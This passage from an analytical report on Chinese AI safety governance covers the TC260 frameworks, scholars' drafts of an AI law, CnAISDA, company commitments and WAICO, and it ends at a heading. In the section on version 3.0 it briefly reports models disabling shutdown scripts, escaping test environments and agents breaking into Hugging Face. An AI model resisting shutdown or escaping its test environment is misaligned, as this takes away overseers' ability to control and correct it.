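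In July 2024, a meeting of the party's Central Committee known as the Third Plenum called for AI safety supervision, which probably gave the CAC a political reason to act. A researcher at a think tank close to the security services later predicted that the plenum's decision would make AI safety a key area of work for five years. But the decision listed no particular risks, so it can't explain why self-replication appeared in the framework two months later. The official notices for 2.0 and 3.0 describe the frameworks as carrying out Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative and don't credit the plenum.

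The wording of version 1.0 resembles the Beijing red lines on self-replication and power-seeking, but it also mentions self-awareness, which the scientists had not. These ideas were also common in English-language writing on AI by then. TC260's drafters could have taken them from the Beijing statement, from foreign papers or from colleagues who had read both. People who had not attended the dialogues also read such material. In commentary on version 1.0, researchers at Zhongguancun Laboratory, a national laboratory in Beijing, quoted both Geoffrey Hinton and the Venice meeting.

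The *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, by Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, seems an unlikely source for version 2.0, even though it came out two months earlier, in July 2025. The passage on self-replication and power-seeking was already in version 1.0. The paper also proposes a quite different system from TC260's five levels, with red lines for outcomes that society should never accept and yellow lines that give early warning, for dangers such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control. A developer whose model crosses a yellow line has to strengthen its safeguards. TC260 didn't adopt these lines in its grading system, and two months would have been very little time to add them to a document that so many organisations had to discuss.

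In November 2025, about 40 experts led by Zeng Yi and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge published a report for the World Internet Conference, which the CAC organises. It came too late for version 2.0 but could have influenced 3.0. The experts asked governments to agree on "uncontrollable risks that could threaten human survival and development", and proposed an international emergency procedure that could suspend dangerous experiments and halt the use of a model. TC260's call for agreed norms on catastrophic risk is similar but much vaguer. The phrase about human survival had already appeared in Hong's commentary on version 2.0, so it may have come from the CAC's side.

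Version 3.0 most clearly matches events and research abroad. The detail about disabled shutdown scripts closely resembles an experiment that Palisade Research, an American group, published in 2025. The cases of models breaking out of tests resemble two incidents in the summer of 2026. In July, escaped OpenAI agents broke into the model repository Hugging Face, and in August, Moonshot's Kimi K3, a Chinese model, got around a test environment at Britain's AI Security Institute. TC260 attributes its examples only to industry reports and research.

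Experts as a group are known to have helped draft at least version 2.0, but there is no record of any person or institution proposing the passages on loss of control. The experts probably had the most effect on version 1.0, where the public record of their work is weakest. In 2024 no major incident had forced the regulator, which mostly worried about political content, to consider loss of control, so somebody who knew the research had to suggest it. By 2026 the news alone might have prompted the regulator to address it, and the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, was also warning that advanced American models threatened China's infrastructure.

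The ideas may later have reached the leadership. At the World AI Conference in July 2026, Xi referred to "loss of control", which DigiChina called his first known mention of this risk in connection with AI specifically. TC260 had used the idea 22 months earlier. Xi also asked officials to watch AI's "intrinsic" and "derivative" risks, which match two of the three groups in Framework 2.0. This pairing is unusual enough to suggest that the speechwriters knew the framework. However, DigiChina doubted that China's leaders were thinking of AI systems that pursue goals their developers never intended.

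## Why have the scholars' drafts of an AI law not been enacted?

China still had no general AI law in November 2026, more than three years after the State Council announced that it would prepare one. In the meantime, legal scholars have published three complete drafts. Officials have mostly chosen narrower rules instead, and have added AI clauses to existing laws. The government has not published its own bill, so it is too early to say how much of the scholars' work will reach the final law.

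### The expert drafts

Zhou Hui, deputy director of the Cyber and Information Law Research Office at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences (CASS), leads the group behind the Model AI Law. The group published version 1.0 in August 2023, two months after the State Council's announcement, and version 2.0 in April 2024. The multilingual edition of version 3.0 is dated June 2025. *The Model Artificial Intelligence Law (MAIL) v.3.0* lists 30 authors, including Fu Hongyu of Alibaba.

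Zhang Linghan of China University of Political Science and Law led the rival "scholars' draft" of March 16, 2024. *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) lists seven drafters. Six are from universities, and one, Cheng Ying, is from CAICT, the MIIT think tank.

The table compares the scholars' draft with version 1.0 of the Model Law, as translated on DigiChina. A "negative list" here means a list of products and services that need a permit, while everything else only has to be registered.

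| Subject | Model AI Law 1.0 | Scholars' draft |
|---|---|---|
| Regulator | New National AI Office | Existing departments, plus a coordination mechanism |
| Licensing | Permit for anything on the negative list, including research | Only where other laws require it |
| Foundation models | Risk management and a supervisory body of mostly outside members | Extra duties above an unspecified size |
| Liability | Developers and providers must prove they were not at fault | Only providers of "critical AI" must prove this |
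| Open-source AI | State support, no exemption | Exempt if free |
| Highest fine | 50 million yuan or 4% of yearly revenue | 50 million yuan or 5% of yearly revenue |

Under the Model Law, a company that wanted to train a large new model would need a permit before starting research if models of this kind were on the negative list. The National AI Office would make a first check within 10 working days and normally decide within 45 days. The person in charge would have to be a Chinese citizen. If a later upgrade changed the risks, the company would have to apply again, which would be awkward for developers who release new versions every few months.

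Under the scholars' draft, the company could start at once. If the authorities later classed the model as critical AI, the company would have seven working days to register it. It would also have to set up a safety department, prepare an emergency plan and assess the risks at least once a year.

But if the company released the model as free, open-source software, the scholars' draft would not apply to it. This is the draft's biggest gap on frontier risk, because nobody can recall a model once other people have copied it. The draft requires developers of "general AI", which it defines broadly enough to cover current chatbots, to align their systems with human values and report their safety assessments, but developers of free, open-source models would be exempt.

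The two groups' positions have since moved closer together. Version 3.0 of the Model Law keeps the negative list but adds incentives for open-source AI and a "safe harbor" that limits liability for generative AI. In 2025 Zhou Hui and Zhang Linghan published an article in *Science* with co-authors from companies including Alibaba and DeepSeek. They pointed to extreme risks from the misuse of open-source models and recommended "a more cautious approach" to frontier models, according to AI Safety in China.

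In early 2026 the CASS group outlined ten changes for a version 4.0. Developers would have to monitor and assess risks and take technical measures against catastrophes that start with loss of control or cascading failures. Zhang's group called for safety standards for frontier models and rules on who is accountable for extreme risks.

Zhejiang University published a third draft around the beginning of October 2026. Red Star News reported that the drafters had cut it from 174 articles to 99 in five rounds of revision. Version 2.0 followed on November 7, with more detail on AI agents. Yang (2026), in *浙大发布《人工智能法》建议稿2.0版* ("Zhejiang University releases version 2.0 of its AI law proposal"), gives examples of problems this version addresses, such as who pays when an agent orders the wrong meal.

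### The official timetable

The State Council's legislative plans for 2023 and 2024 both listed a draft AI law that the government would prepare for the legislature. But Concordia AI's *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024) noted that two planning documents issued by the legislature's Standing Committee after the 2023 announcement did not directly mention the law.

In 2025 the State Council dropped the AI law from its plan and promised only to "advance legislation for the sound development of AI", which could mean several laws or a few amendments. Zhang Linghan argued in the *Legal Daily* that an AI law was as necessary and urgent as before. Geopolitechs' *China's AI Law* (2025) reported that Zhang pointed out that the Stamp Tax Law had also dropped off the yearly lists before the legislature passed it. Zhang had an obvious interest in this reading, though the plans for 2026 partly support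 it.

At the legislature's 2025 session, Quan Heng of the Shanghai Academy of Social Sciences and several other deputies also proposed an AI law, with four risk classes much like those in the European Union's AI Act. The legislature's committees reported on such proposals at the end of the year but gave no meaningful update on the AI law, according to Changhao in *Updates on NPC Delegates' 2025 Legislative Proposals*.

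On October 28, 2025, the Standing Committee put AI into the Cybersecurity Law instead. The new Article 20 commits the state to supporting AI research, improving ethics rules and strengthening the monitoring and assessment of risks. It also encourages the use of AI in cybersecurity. The article is in the chapter on support and promotion and gives developers no new duties. Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China’s AI Governance* describes it as a legislative basis for later AI rules. That could help ministries, because under the Legislation Law they cannot impose new duties without a basis in a higher-ranking text.

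The idea of a comprehensive law returned in 2026. In March the legislature's Standing Committee promised only to "strengthen research" on AI legislation, according to China Daily's *Top legislature supports reform, development through quality legislation* (2026). On May 11 the State Council went further, announcing that it would accelerate "comprehensive legislation" for the healthy development of AI. The Standing Committee was more cautious. In its plan of the same day, it asked the relevant departments to study and draft AI legislation, which it would then consider "as appropriate", Legal Daily reported.

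The Straits Times reported that in August Sun Xiaobo, the senior foreign ministry official responsible for AI, told a UN meeting that China was speeding up research on broader AI legislation. Sun's ministry does not write domestic AI rules, so a later statement from the NDRC, the economic planning agency, probably matters more. Caixin reported that on November 3 Wang Ruomeng, a deputy head of the NDRC's innovation department, promised faster work on "foundational, comprehensive" AI legislation, along with laws on data, computing power and algorithms.

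Three days later, the Standing Committee ended a session in which it ratified the agreement to establish a World AI Cooperation Organization. The laws it passed were on other subjects, such as cross-border corruption and Antarctica, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption, ratifies agreement on establishing World AI* (2026). An AI law looks unlikely before the summer of 2027 at the usual pace of three readings.

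### Why has it taken so long?

The best-supported explanation is that officials prefer narrow rules. Zhi Zhenfeng, a researcher at CASS's own Institute of Law, defended this approach in an interview excerpted in China Daily's *AI governance calls for effective legislation* (2026). Zhi argued that industries use AI so differently that a comprehensive law could easily be too general. In the longer Legal Daily version, Zhi said that the right time for such a law depended on how well lawmakers understood the technology, its uses and the effects of existing rules.

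Official practice fits this explanation. Besides the clause in the Cybersecurity Law, a draft revision of the Road Traffic Safety Law has a chapter on autonomous vehicles, according to Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026). But a preference for narrow rules can't explain why the State Council listed a general AI law in 2023 and 2024 and then dropped it.

Fear of slowing the industry may explain the change. "Sound development" is the language of industrial policy, and according to the Geopolitechs article, a comprehensive law like the EU's would be a genuine surprise. But a general law doesn't have to be strict. The scholars' draft promises companies access to computing power, public data and tax credits, and would let them train models on copyrighted works, in most cases without paying.

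A single law could even reduce companies' compliance work. The Zhejiang draft responds to their complaints about duplicated compliance work and too many procedures before launch, according to Caixin's *浙大版人工智能法建议稿出炉 如何为AI划定法律边界* (2026) ("Zhejiang University's AI law proposal is out"). Worries about industry therefore better explain why China has no strict AI law than why it has no AI law at all.

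Rivalry between ministries is a plausible but poorly documented reason. A general law has to settle who is in charge, and the Model Law's National AI Office would take over work that the CAC and MIIT now do. The Procuratorate Daily's *破解AI治理难题，立法该如何发力？* (2026) ("How can legislation solve the problems of AI governance?") criticised traditional law-making because each department looks after its own area. Separate departmental rules let the ministries put off deciding who is in charge. However, there is no public account of a ministry blocking the law, and the scholars' draft shows that one can be written without a new regulator.

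Disagreement between the drafting groups over the law's content is the weakest explanation, because the legislature could choose between a permit system and registration, and the groups increasingly share members. Disagreement about timing may matter more. When a CASS researcher such as Zhi recommends waiting until conditions are ripe, officials who want to delay can also quote an expert.

### Have the drafts had other effects?

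According to Concordia AI's 2024 report, officials from the CAC, the foreign ministry, MOST and the legislature's Legislative Affairs Commission, whose staff work on bills, attended a meeting to discuss the scholars' draft. The meeting is the closest thing on record to the drafts being used to train officials, but it doesn't show that anyone there adopted the ideas.

Local rules are another possible outlet for the scholars' proposals. In August 2026 the city of Hangzhou published a draft regulation with a separate chapter on open-source AI. Huang (2026), in *首次将“开源开放”设为独立章节 杭州“AI新规”请你来提意见* ("Hangzhou asks for comments on its new AI rules"), reported that the draft proposed protection from liability for open-source data, safety grading for open-source projects and wider permission to train on copyrighted material.

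The scholars' draft had proposed similar treatment of open-source AI and copyright two years earlier. But Hangzhou's economic planners wrote the regulation, and they could have got the same ideas from local companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek, which both release open models.

Local rules can later influence national ones. Outlook's *AI立法地方探路* (2026) ("Local governments scout the way for AI legislation") describes local rules as preparation for more forward-looking safety regulation. Wang, Zhu and colleagues, several of whom also worked on the Model Law, found in *Artificial Intelligence “Law(s)” in China* (2025) that autonomous driving and financial AI had moved from local trials to national standards. An idea that the legislature ignores could therefore still reach national policy if a city tries it first.

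The evidence that the drafts influenced national standards is weak. Both drafts classify AI by its importance to the economy and society and by the harm it could do, and TC260 later began work on a standard for grading AI risks. But these criteria come almost word for word from the 2021 Data Security Law, so TC260 could have taken the idea of grading from that law.

### What can the four tests show without an official bill?

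The State Council had already announced plans for an AI law before Zhou Hui's group published anything, so the scholars' drafts could not have put the law on the agenda. They could still influence the eventual bill, but until it appears there is very little official wording to compare them with. Article 20 of the Cybersecurity Law contains none of their distinctive mechanisms, and its general provisions on ethics and risk monitoring could have come from many earlier documents.

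Zhang's group met with officials, so it had access, but it is unclear who is writing the official text. So far, the drafts have probably had little effect on what the government has done. The State Council wanted a law before the scholars had written one, then dropped the law from its plan while they were campaigning for it.

The wording of the first official bill will be much better evidence of the scholars' influence. A negative list would prove little, since China already uses such lists for foreign investment. A special category of "critical AI" that includes foundation models above a certain size would quite strongly suggest that the bill drew on the scholars' draft.

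## How did Chinese experts build a counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes?

In February 2025 a group of Chinese professors and institute heads launched the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) in Paris. They presented it as China's version of the government-backed AI safety institutes that Britain, the United States and others had set up to study the risks of advanced AI. Chinese experts had pushed for such a body for months, and unlike the AI law, it now exists. But it has no known authority over Chinese developers, and China's leadership has since put much more diplomatic effort into a different organisation.

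### From Bletchley to San Francisco

In May 2023 several Chinese academics and business leaders, including Zeng Yi, signed a one-sentence statement by the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit. The statement ranked the risk of human extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Singer and colleagues argue that prominent Chinese names on such statements helped make AI safety a legitimate subject for policy in China.

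That November the British government invited China to the first AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park, despite fierce opposition. Wu Zhaohui, a vice minister of science and technology, led a delegation of academics. China signed the final declaration, which recognised that the most capable models could cause catastrophic harm. The British and American governments announced the first two safety institutes at the summit. Afterwards Zeng joined the advisory panel of the *International AI Safety Report*, led by the Canadian scientist Yoshua Bengio, and Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI became one of the report's writers.

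Chinese representatives attended the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, but China did not join the countries that promised to build a network of institutes. The network first met in San Francisco that November. China was not among its ten members, though some Chinese experts took part in individual meetings.

Outsiders don't know whether the organisers kept China out or Beijing held back. In *Where's China's AI Safety Institute?*, written the week of the San Francisco meeting, Elmgren and Guest suggested that if Beijing copied a Western model to join a Western-led group and was then refused, the embarrassment would be worse than staying away.

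### Rival bids in Beijing and Shanghai

The idea of a Chinese institute came up publicly at BAAI's annual conference in Beijing in June 2024, when several Chinese panellists responded enthusiastically to comments by Max Tegmark, a US-based AI researcher. In July, Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin, a former president of Baidu who is now at Tsinghua, called for China to set up an institute and join the others.

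Several groups wanted to be China's counterpart to the foreign AI safety institutes. A Shanghai body with a name much like theirs started work in July, and Zeng's Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance followed in September. It shortened its name to "Beijing-AISI" and hosted a meeting with the British institute in October. Websites also appeared that claimed to represent a Chinese safety institute, and at least one did not identify who ran it.

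The best early clue to the outcome was a slide Zeng showed during a speech at the United Nations in September 2024. It mentioned a "China AI Development and Safety Research Network", a literal translation of the Chinese name under which CnAISDA appeared five months later. Either officials adopted Zeng's proposal, or they had already chosen the name and he knew it.

DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025) pointed out that neither Zeng's own institute nor the Shanghai group became a member. Zeng was included through his post at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, whose Institute of Automation did join. Singer and colleagues think that the government preferred a network because it did not have to choose a single institution. That could be true alongside the less flattering explanation in Geopolitechs' *Notes from the Paris AI Action Summit*, that China's research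 institutions had no common leadership on safety and the government had not made up its mind.

### The launch in Paris

China sent Vice Premier Zhang Guoqing to the Paris summit as Xi's special representative, a much more senior figure than the vice minister at Bletchley. CnAISDA launched on February 11, 2025, at a side event hosted by I-AIIG and the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute. (Some accounts date its founding to June 2025, when the Carnegie Endowment published its study of the association.) Xue Lan introduced the association and Yao gave the keynote. Fu Ying, who became its main public advocate, spoke about it at another event.

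The eight founding members are:

- Tsinghua University, Peking University and the Institute of Automation
- three state-backed laboratories: BAAI, Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute
- two think tanks under MIIT: CAICT and CCID

Tsinghua holds one of the eight seats but has more influence than that seat alone would give it, because Xue, Yao and Fu all work there and Yao also heads the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute.

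For the Carnegie study, Singer and colleagues conducted dozens of interviews and reviewed hundreds of Chinese media reports and party documents. They found no sign that CnAISDA had its own staff, research teams or budget, whereas Britain's institute had more than 100 full-time employees and £50 million a year. CnAISDA did not seem designed to test models, although some of its members test them. The researchers concluded that its main purpose was to represent China in international discussions, including those with other safety institutes, and that it also advised the government.

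The association's English-only website supports this conclusion, since a body meant to guide Chinese developers would surely have published something in Chinese. Singer and colleagues are less certain about motives, but they think the government supported CnAISDA mainly to take part in global talks rather than out of deep concern about safety. That is plausible, but the leaders who approved the association have never explained their reasons.

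It is also unclear who approved it. Fu wrote that CnAISDA had government support. An official of the NDRC, the economic planning agency, later confirmed this in public, according to a follow-up article by the same three researchers, Elmgren, Singer and Guest (2025), in *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*

### Red lines, and a quarrel about open-source models

At the launch, the founders handed out a document with six proposals for international cooperation. The third is the most important for frontier risk. In the English version, scientists and governments would agree on red lines and "set early warning thresholds" for AI systems that could threaten humanity with catastrophe or extinction. The Chinese version, which the Carnegie study also reprints, also calls for agreed red lines and early warning, but it is weaker because it does not mention thresholds.

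This difference matters because outsiders can check whether a model has crossed a threshold, while a general duty to warn leaves the laboratory to decide when there is cause for worry. If governments agreed to set the threshold at a model's ability to copy itself to another computer without help, for example, a laboratory could test for that.

Neither version lists any red lines. Xue and Yao had signed a specific list of them a year earlier in Beijing, at one of the International Dialogues on AI Safety. The founders probably settled for vaguer language because eight institutions, two of them inside a ministry, had to accept it.

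In their first proposal, the founders wanted the world to be able to stop the spread and operation of dangerous models. That goal is hard to reconcile with an article Fu published in the *South China Morning Post* on February 12. Bengio had warned that releasing ever more powerful models as open source could lead to catastrophe. According to Singer and colleagues, Fu accepted that open models may be easier to misuse, but replied that their transparency makes problems easier to find. On balance, Fu thought them safer than the closed models of leading Western companies.

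Fu has a good argument about ordinary faults, since thousands of outside programmers can find and repair a flaw in an open model. But the argument doesn't work for misuse, because nobody can recall copies of a model after its release. Bengio's warning is therefore stronger for the catastrophic risks in the founders' document. Fu's position also suits Chinese industry, which includes many of the leading open-source developers.

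Xue had made a broader case for cooperation in July 2024, as lead drafter of a working paper by several Chinese institutions. The paper treated AI safety as a "global public good", a term that also appears in the Venice statement. If every country gains from one country's safety work, each has a reason to wait for others to do it, so governments need to share the effort.

Safety research can also make a model more useful, and American officials worry that technical cooperation could improve Chinese AI with military uses. They see a safety technique of this kind as a public good that also helps a rival. The idea of safety as a public good gives Chinese experts a reason to talk to foreigners, but neither side can use it to decide which techniques are safe to share.

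### What did 17 companies promise?

Chinese institutions also made a domestic version of a foreign idea, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. AI companies from several countries signed these at the Seoul summit in May 2024, promising to publish frameworks defining the levels of risk at which they would take protective measures. The Chinese start-up Zhipu AI was among them. MiniMax and 01.AI joined shortly before the Paris summit, when the organisers added their names to a website without announcement.

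On December 24, 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and Tencent, signed domestic "AI Safety Commitments" organised by the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, which works closely with CAICT. The alliance is also close to MIIT. A former vice minister chairs its strategic committee, and a serving MIIT official attended its meeting in February 2026, according to SESEC's *China's Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance 16th Plenary Meeting in 2026*.

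| Subject | Seoul commitments | Chinese commitments |
|---|---|---|
| First signed | May 2024 | December 2024 |
| Chinese signatories | Zhipu AI, later MiniMax and 01.AI | 17, including these three |
| Risk thresholds | Central to the promise | Much less emphasis |
| Testing | Assess models against the thresholds | Rigorous safety tests, including simulated attacks |
| Organisation | A published safety framework | A safety team and a process for managing risks |
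| Other promises | Transparency, safety research | The same, plus data and infrastructure security |
| Penalties | None | None |

The Chinese commitments are close to those from Seoul on testing, transparency and research. The main difference is that a company that follows the Seoul text has to say in advance what would make it add safeguards or stop. Under the Chinese text, a company could run the same tests, find a dangerous ability and only then decide whether it mattered. Elmgren and colleagues overlooked this difference when they wrote that the Chinese commitments "closely mirror" those from Seoul.

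CAICT tried to follow up by asking the companies to describe their safety teams and test data by March 15, 2025, so that it could collect good practice. AI Safety in China reported that CAICT also encouraged them to share their methods of evaluating risk and pointed to documents by OpenAI and Anthropic, so CAICT was not hiding the idea's foreign origin.

There is little evidence that the companies kept their promises. According to Elmgren and colleagues, none of the three Chinese signatories had fulfilled the Seoul commitments by October 2025, and compliance elsewhere was patchy. CAICT's request produced no known public list of who had answered or what they had done. A company may have set up a safety team without telling anyone, although transparency was one of the promises.

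After conversations at Shanghai's World AI Conference in July 2026, Alvin Wang Graylin of the Asia Society reported that China's leading laboratories generally treated safety as compliance with government rules rather than as a research priority of their own (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*). Several people told Graylin that American limits on chip sales left laboratories with less computing power for safety tests. This may be true, but the argument also serves companies that want the chips.

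### What has CnAISDA done since Paris?

CnAISDA's public activity has centred on the same Shanghai conference. In July 2025 CnAISDA held several well-attended panels there with foreign experts, on subjects such as the risks of AI agents and technical ways to verify international agreements. Companies also renewed the December commitments under its name, with slightly more on frontier risks and international cooperation. DeepSeek, the best-known signatory of the first version, did not sign again. Three months later CnAISDA still had no dedicated staff, budget or Chinese-language website.

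In July 2026 it organised a closed-door evening on frontier AI and critical infrastructure. More than 70 people came, including delegation members from Britain, the United States, the Netherlands, Singapore, South Korea and India, according to I-AIIG's *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on "Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure"* (2026). Yao named misuse, loss of control over long tasks and "cognitive erosion" as kinds of risk. Xue spoke about assessing countries' AI capabilities. A researcher from Shanghai AI Laboratory presented a model for judging how mature an organisation's safety work is.

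The evening shows that CnAISDA can bring Chinese specialists together with people from countries whose governments are wary of China. It also shows how little the association does by itself, since the research came from Tsinghua and Shanghai AI Laboratory, and three of the four co-hosts were Tsinghua institutes. Participants were still discussing what role AI safety institutions should have.

Paul Triolo, who also attended the 2026 conference, thinks foreigners are mistaken to look for a single Chinese institute. In Graylin and colleagues, he describes a division of labour. Shanghai AI Laboratory builds the tools for testing advanced models, Tsinghua and Zeng's institute work out which risks to test for, and bodies such as CAICT and TC260 write standards. CnAISDA is one part of this network.

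The tests run by CnAISDA's members have improved a good deal since 2025, but the network has no centre, and its members know of no companies they can compel to take part. Triolo found little public evidence that Shanghai AI Laboratory has legal authority to examine a company's model before release. CAICT also relies on invitations, and ChinAI reported that companies register for its safety assessments. If DeepSeek or Alibaba declined to show CnAISDA's members a new model, no known rule would let them insist. The CAC can demand tests before release, but it is not a member and its tests concentrate on content.

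### Has the World AI Cooperation Organization replaced it?

On July 26, 2025, Premier Li Qiang proposed a world organisation for cooperation on AI, according to China Daily's *China proposes global cooperation body on AI* (2025). Two months later, Geopolitechs predicted that the organisation would replace CnAISDA as China's main body for AI safety governance and represent China and its allies abroad.

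The new World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) now outranks CnAISDA. Foreign Minister Wang Yi and representatives of 28 other countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on July 16, 2026. The agreement makes WAICO an independent intergovernmental organisation headquartered there, according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026). Xi announced it the next day and called it a milestone in the history of AI, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). No Chinese leader has given CnAISDA comparable public support.

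More countries, including Vietnam, Iran and Togo, signed at the end of July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). By November, WAICO had 38 founding members. On November 6, China's legislature became the first to ratify the agreement. Three days later, a foreign ministry spokesman said China would keep working to get the organisation into operation, with a focus on practical cooperation and training for developing countries, Xinhua reported.

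WAICO therefore has a different job from CnAISDA, at least for now. Its members include Russia, Pakistan, Indonesia and Brazil but no major Western democracy, so it can't connect China with the British or American institutes. Xi's main offer at the launch was 5,000 training places for people from developing countries over five years. CnAISDA held its evening event with British and American guests two days after the signing ceremony, and I-AIIG's report on the event still described the association as representing China in exchanges with foreign safety institutes.

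The prediction was right about the leadership's attention but has so far been wrong about CnAISDA's function. WAICO has taken up one of the six proposals the founders made in Paris, that leading countries help others build their capacity. The agreement mentions safety as a general aim, but WAICO has announced no work on red lines or early warning. State media say it will help make AI "an international public good". This is Xi's phrase for AI's benefits, which are easier to offer to 37 other governments than the safety that Xue's phrase refers to.

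### Whose achievement was it?

The experts pass the timing test because they called for a Chinese institute seven months before the launch, but they were not the only influence. Britain and the United States had already set the example, and Beijing had wanted a role in global AI governance since at least 2017. The wording on Zeng's slide is unusually close to the final Chinese name, but that doesn't establish who thought of the name. The evidence on drafting is the strongest of the five cases and lacks only the government's side of the decision. Xue, Yao and Fu presented the association in person, and their institutes host it.

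On the fourth test, China would probably have created some counterpart without these experts, because its absence from the San Francisco meeting was awkward for a country that wanted a say in the rules. The obvious substitute was CAICT, which already tested models and reported to a ministry. But CAICT later ranked loss of control as a fairly low priority, so a counterpart built around it would probably have said less about catastrophe. France and India announced institutes a month before the Paris summit and did not mention that people might lose control of advanced AI. The Chinese founders mentioned human extinction in their launch document, most likely because of the experts' influence.

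The academics deserve less credit for the company commitments. The idea came from the Seoul summit, and an industry alliance tied to CAICT adapted it. The alliance's version largely omitted the thresholds, which Xue and Yao's circle had wanted most.

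## What limits the experts' influence?

Chinese experts can discuss catastrophic AI risk in public, even in party newspapers, but they have little power to slow a technology that the leadership counts on for economic growth and independence from the United States. Most of them also work for the state, and they compete with companies and the security services for officials' attention. When American AI executives called for a slowdown in September 2026, Chinese officials' responses only slightly resembled what China's own scholars had been saying.

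### Growth and self-reliance

The State Council's "AI Plus" plan calls for the adoption of AI agents and smart devices to exceed 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030, according to *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (2026) by Channing Lee of the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), an American think tank. Local officials add to the pressure for speed because they have their own reasons to build computing centres and show that people are using AI.

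China's leaders also view AI differently from the way common in Silicon Valley. Sheehan told the American journalist Derek Thompson, for *How China Thinks About AI* (2026), that Xi sees AI as a technology that helps a huge number of industries. Americans tend to treat each breakthrough or accident as a clue to how soon AI will match human experts at everything. China's leaders don't start from that question, so a Chinese scientist who cites an accident as an early sign of catastrophe has to explain more to them.

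Party theory makes it harder for the experts to influence policy. In June 2026 the party journal *Red Flag Manuscripts* printed an article by Yang Jianlei, who called AI a new "tool of production" with no consciousness or values of its own. Yang listed the panic about machines replacing people among the misunderstandings that could lead to strategic misjudgement. Yang worried about China's dependence on foreign chips for training, the dominance of foreign software and a shortage of people doing basic research. Yang wanted AI development to be "independent and controllable", which here means under Chinese control rather than human control.

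These priorities leave room for safety proposals that do little to slow growth, such as testing models or monitoring accidents, but very little for those that slow it more, such as delaying the next model. While China is behind in computing power, a joint pause could also look like a way to preserve the American lead. The News International (2026) reported that Lian Jye Su of the research firm Omdia called AI a "core sovereignty capability" and said that China was "definitely not receptive" to a pause shaped by American companies.

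### Official posts and public dissent

Many of the experts hold several official posts at once. Chen Zhimin, for example, runs Fudan University's centre for AI governance. Chen is also a vice president of the university and a fellow at a research centre for Xi Jinping Thought, according to the university's page for Chen's *People's Daily* article, *China's Threefold Path in Leading Global AI Governance* (2026). These posts help scholars reach officials but give them a lot to lose if they quarrel with those officials in public.

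Money also limits the experts' influence. Universities reward internal reports that interest the leaders. CnAISDA has no budget of its own, so it could hardly pay for research that officials didn't want.

Chinese media can discuss human extinction from AI, however. On September 10, 2026, the state-run site Guangming Online carried a *Global Times* report on three researchers at the American company Anthropic who feared that uncontrolled AI could destroy humanity within the decade. David Cowhig translated it in *US, PRC Press on AI Doomsday Warnings* (2026). A month earlier, a column on Sina Finance, a commercial site, had explained existential risk and how AI might set off an "intelligence explosion" by improving itself.

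The limits on experts' influence are probably more political than technical. The State Council's 2025 white paper on national security, *新时代的中国国家安全* ("China's National Security in the New Era"), puts political security first, which in practice means protecting the party's rule. A scholar can therefore warn about machines that escape human control, but would take a big risk by arguing that the party's control of very powerful AI might be dangerous.

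Xue Lan's interview with the *People's Daily*, published at the end of July 2026 and translated by the newsletter Pekingnology (2026), is a good example of how to work within these limits. Xue praised Xi's "vision and foresight" and said that no other country was as proactive in guiding AI. But Xue also called loss of control the most concerning of three kinds of AI risk, ahead of misuse and effects on society as a whole, and said that humanity must keep ultimate control.

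Xue was careful about whether it was time for a pause, attributing the question to a growing number of people in the industry. When the interviewer asked whether a pause could work, Xue didn't say yes or no, but described AI that keeps improving itself without human engineers and said, "That is a stage that must be avoided." The praise for Xi, sincere or not, probably made the warning easier for the party's main newspaper to print.

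### Ministries with other jobs

SCSP's Lee argues that the main debate in China is between control and speed, whereas Americans debate safety against speed. By control, Lee means the party's command over information, data and social order. Lee puts the Ministry of State Security (China's civilian intelligence service) and the CAC on the side of control, and the NDRC and MIIT on the side of speed. Specialists in frontier risk have far less authority than either side.

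Lee admits that the two camps overlap. MIIT signed the CAC's labelling rules, for instance, and the CAC supervises TC260, which has done more than any other official body to describe loss of control. There is also little public evidence that ministries are fighting over frontier risk specifically.

The experts' bigger problem may be that no strong ministry has frontier risk as its main job. MOST, whose committee Xue chairs, has lost much of its role in AI policy. The experts have to work through the CAC, whose main concern is content, or MIIT, whose main concern is industry, and either can drop frontier risk without failing at its main task.

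### Companies

Some company leaders have their own route to officials. Qi Xiangdong chairs the cybersecurity firm Qi An Xin and is a member of China's national political advisory body. During the body's annual session in March 2026, Qi told China Electronics News (中国电子报, 2026) that AI needed "safety guardrails", that robots needed specialised protection, and that Qi An Xin had developed a defence system for robots. This is sensible advice, but it is mainly about outsiders attacking AI systems. Companies will pay Qi An Xin to solve that problem, while nobody has a comparable business in stopping models from deceiving their developers.

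The companies that build the models want some of the things Xue fears. Zhipu hopes its next model will be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist has called self-improving AI "a very plain idea", according to Jacques Thibodeau (2026), in *Trump on superintelligence*. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute, an American think tank, told Thompson that Chinese laboratories see themselves as fast followers. They expect to use the results of American companies' hard work on alignment and security. This plan works only if the Americans solve these problems and share the solutions before Chinese models become dangerous.

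Chinese developers give less attention to distant catastrophes than to the rules on political content because, as Lee points out, a breach of those rules can jeopardise a company's future business. DeepSeek reportedly tests its models for frontier risks but doesn't publish the results, so Chinese academics, too, have to debate the country's best-known models without some of the most relevant evidence.

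### The security services

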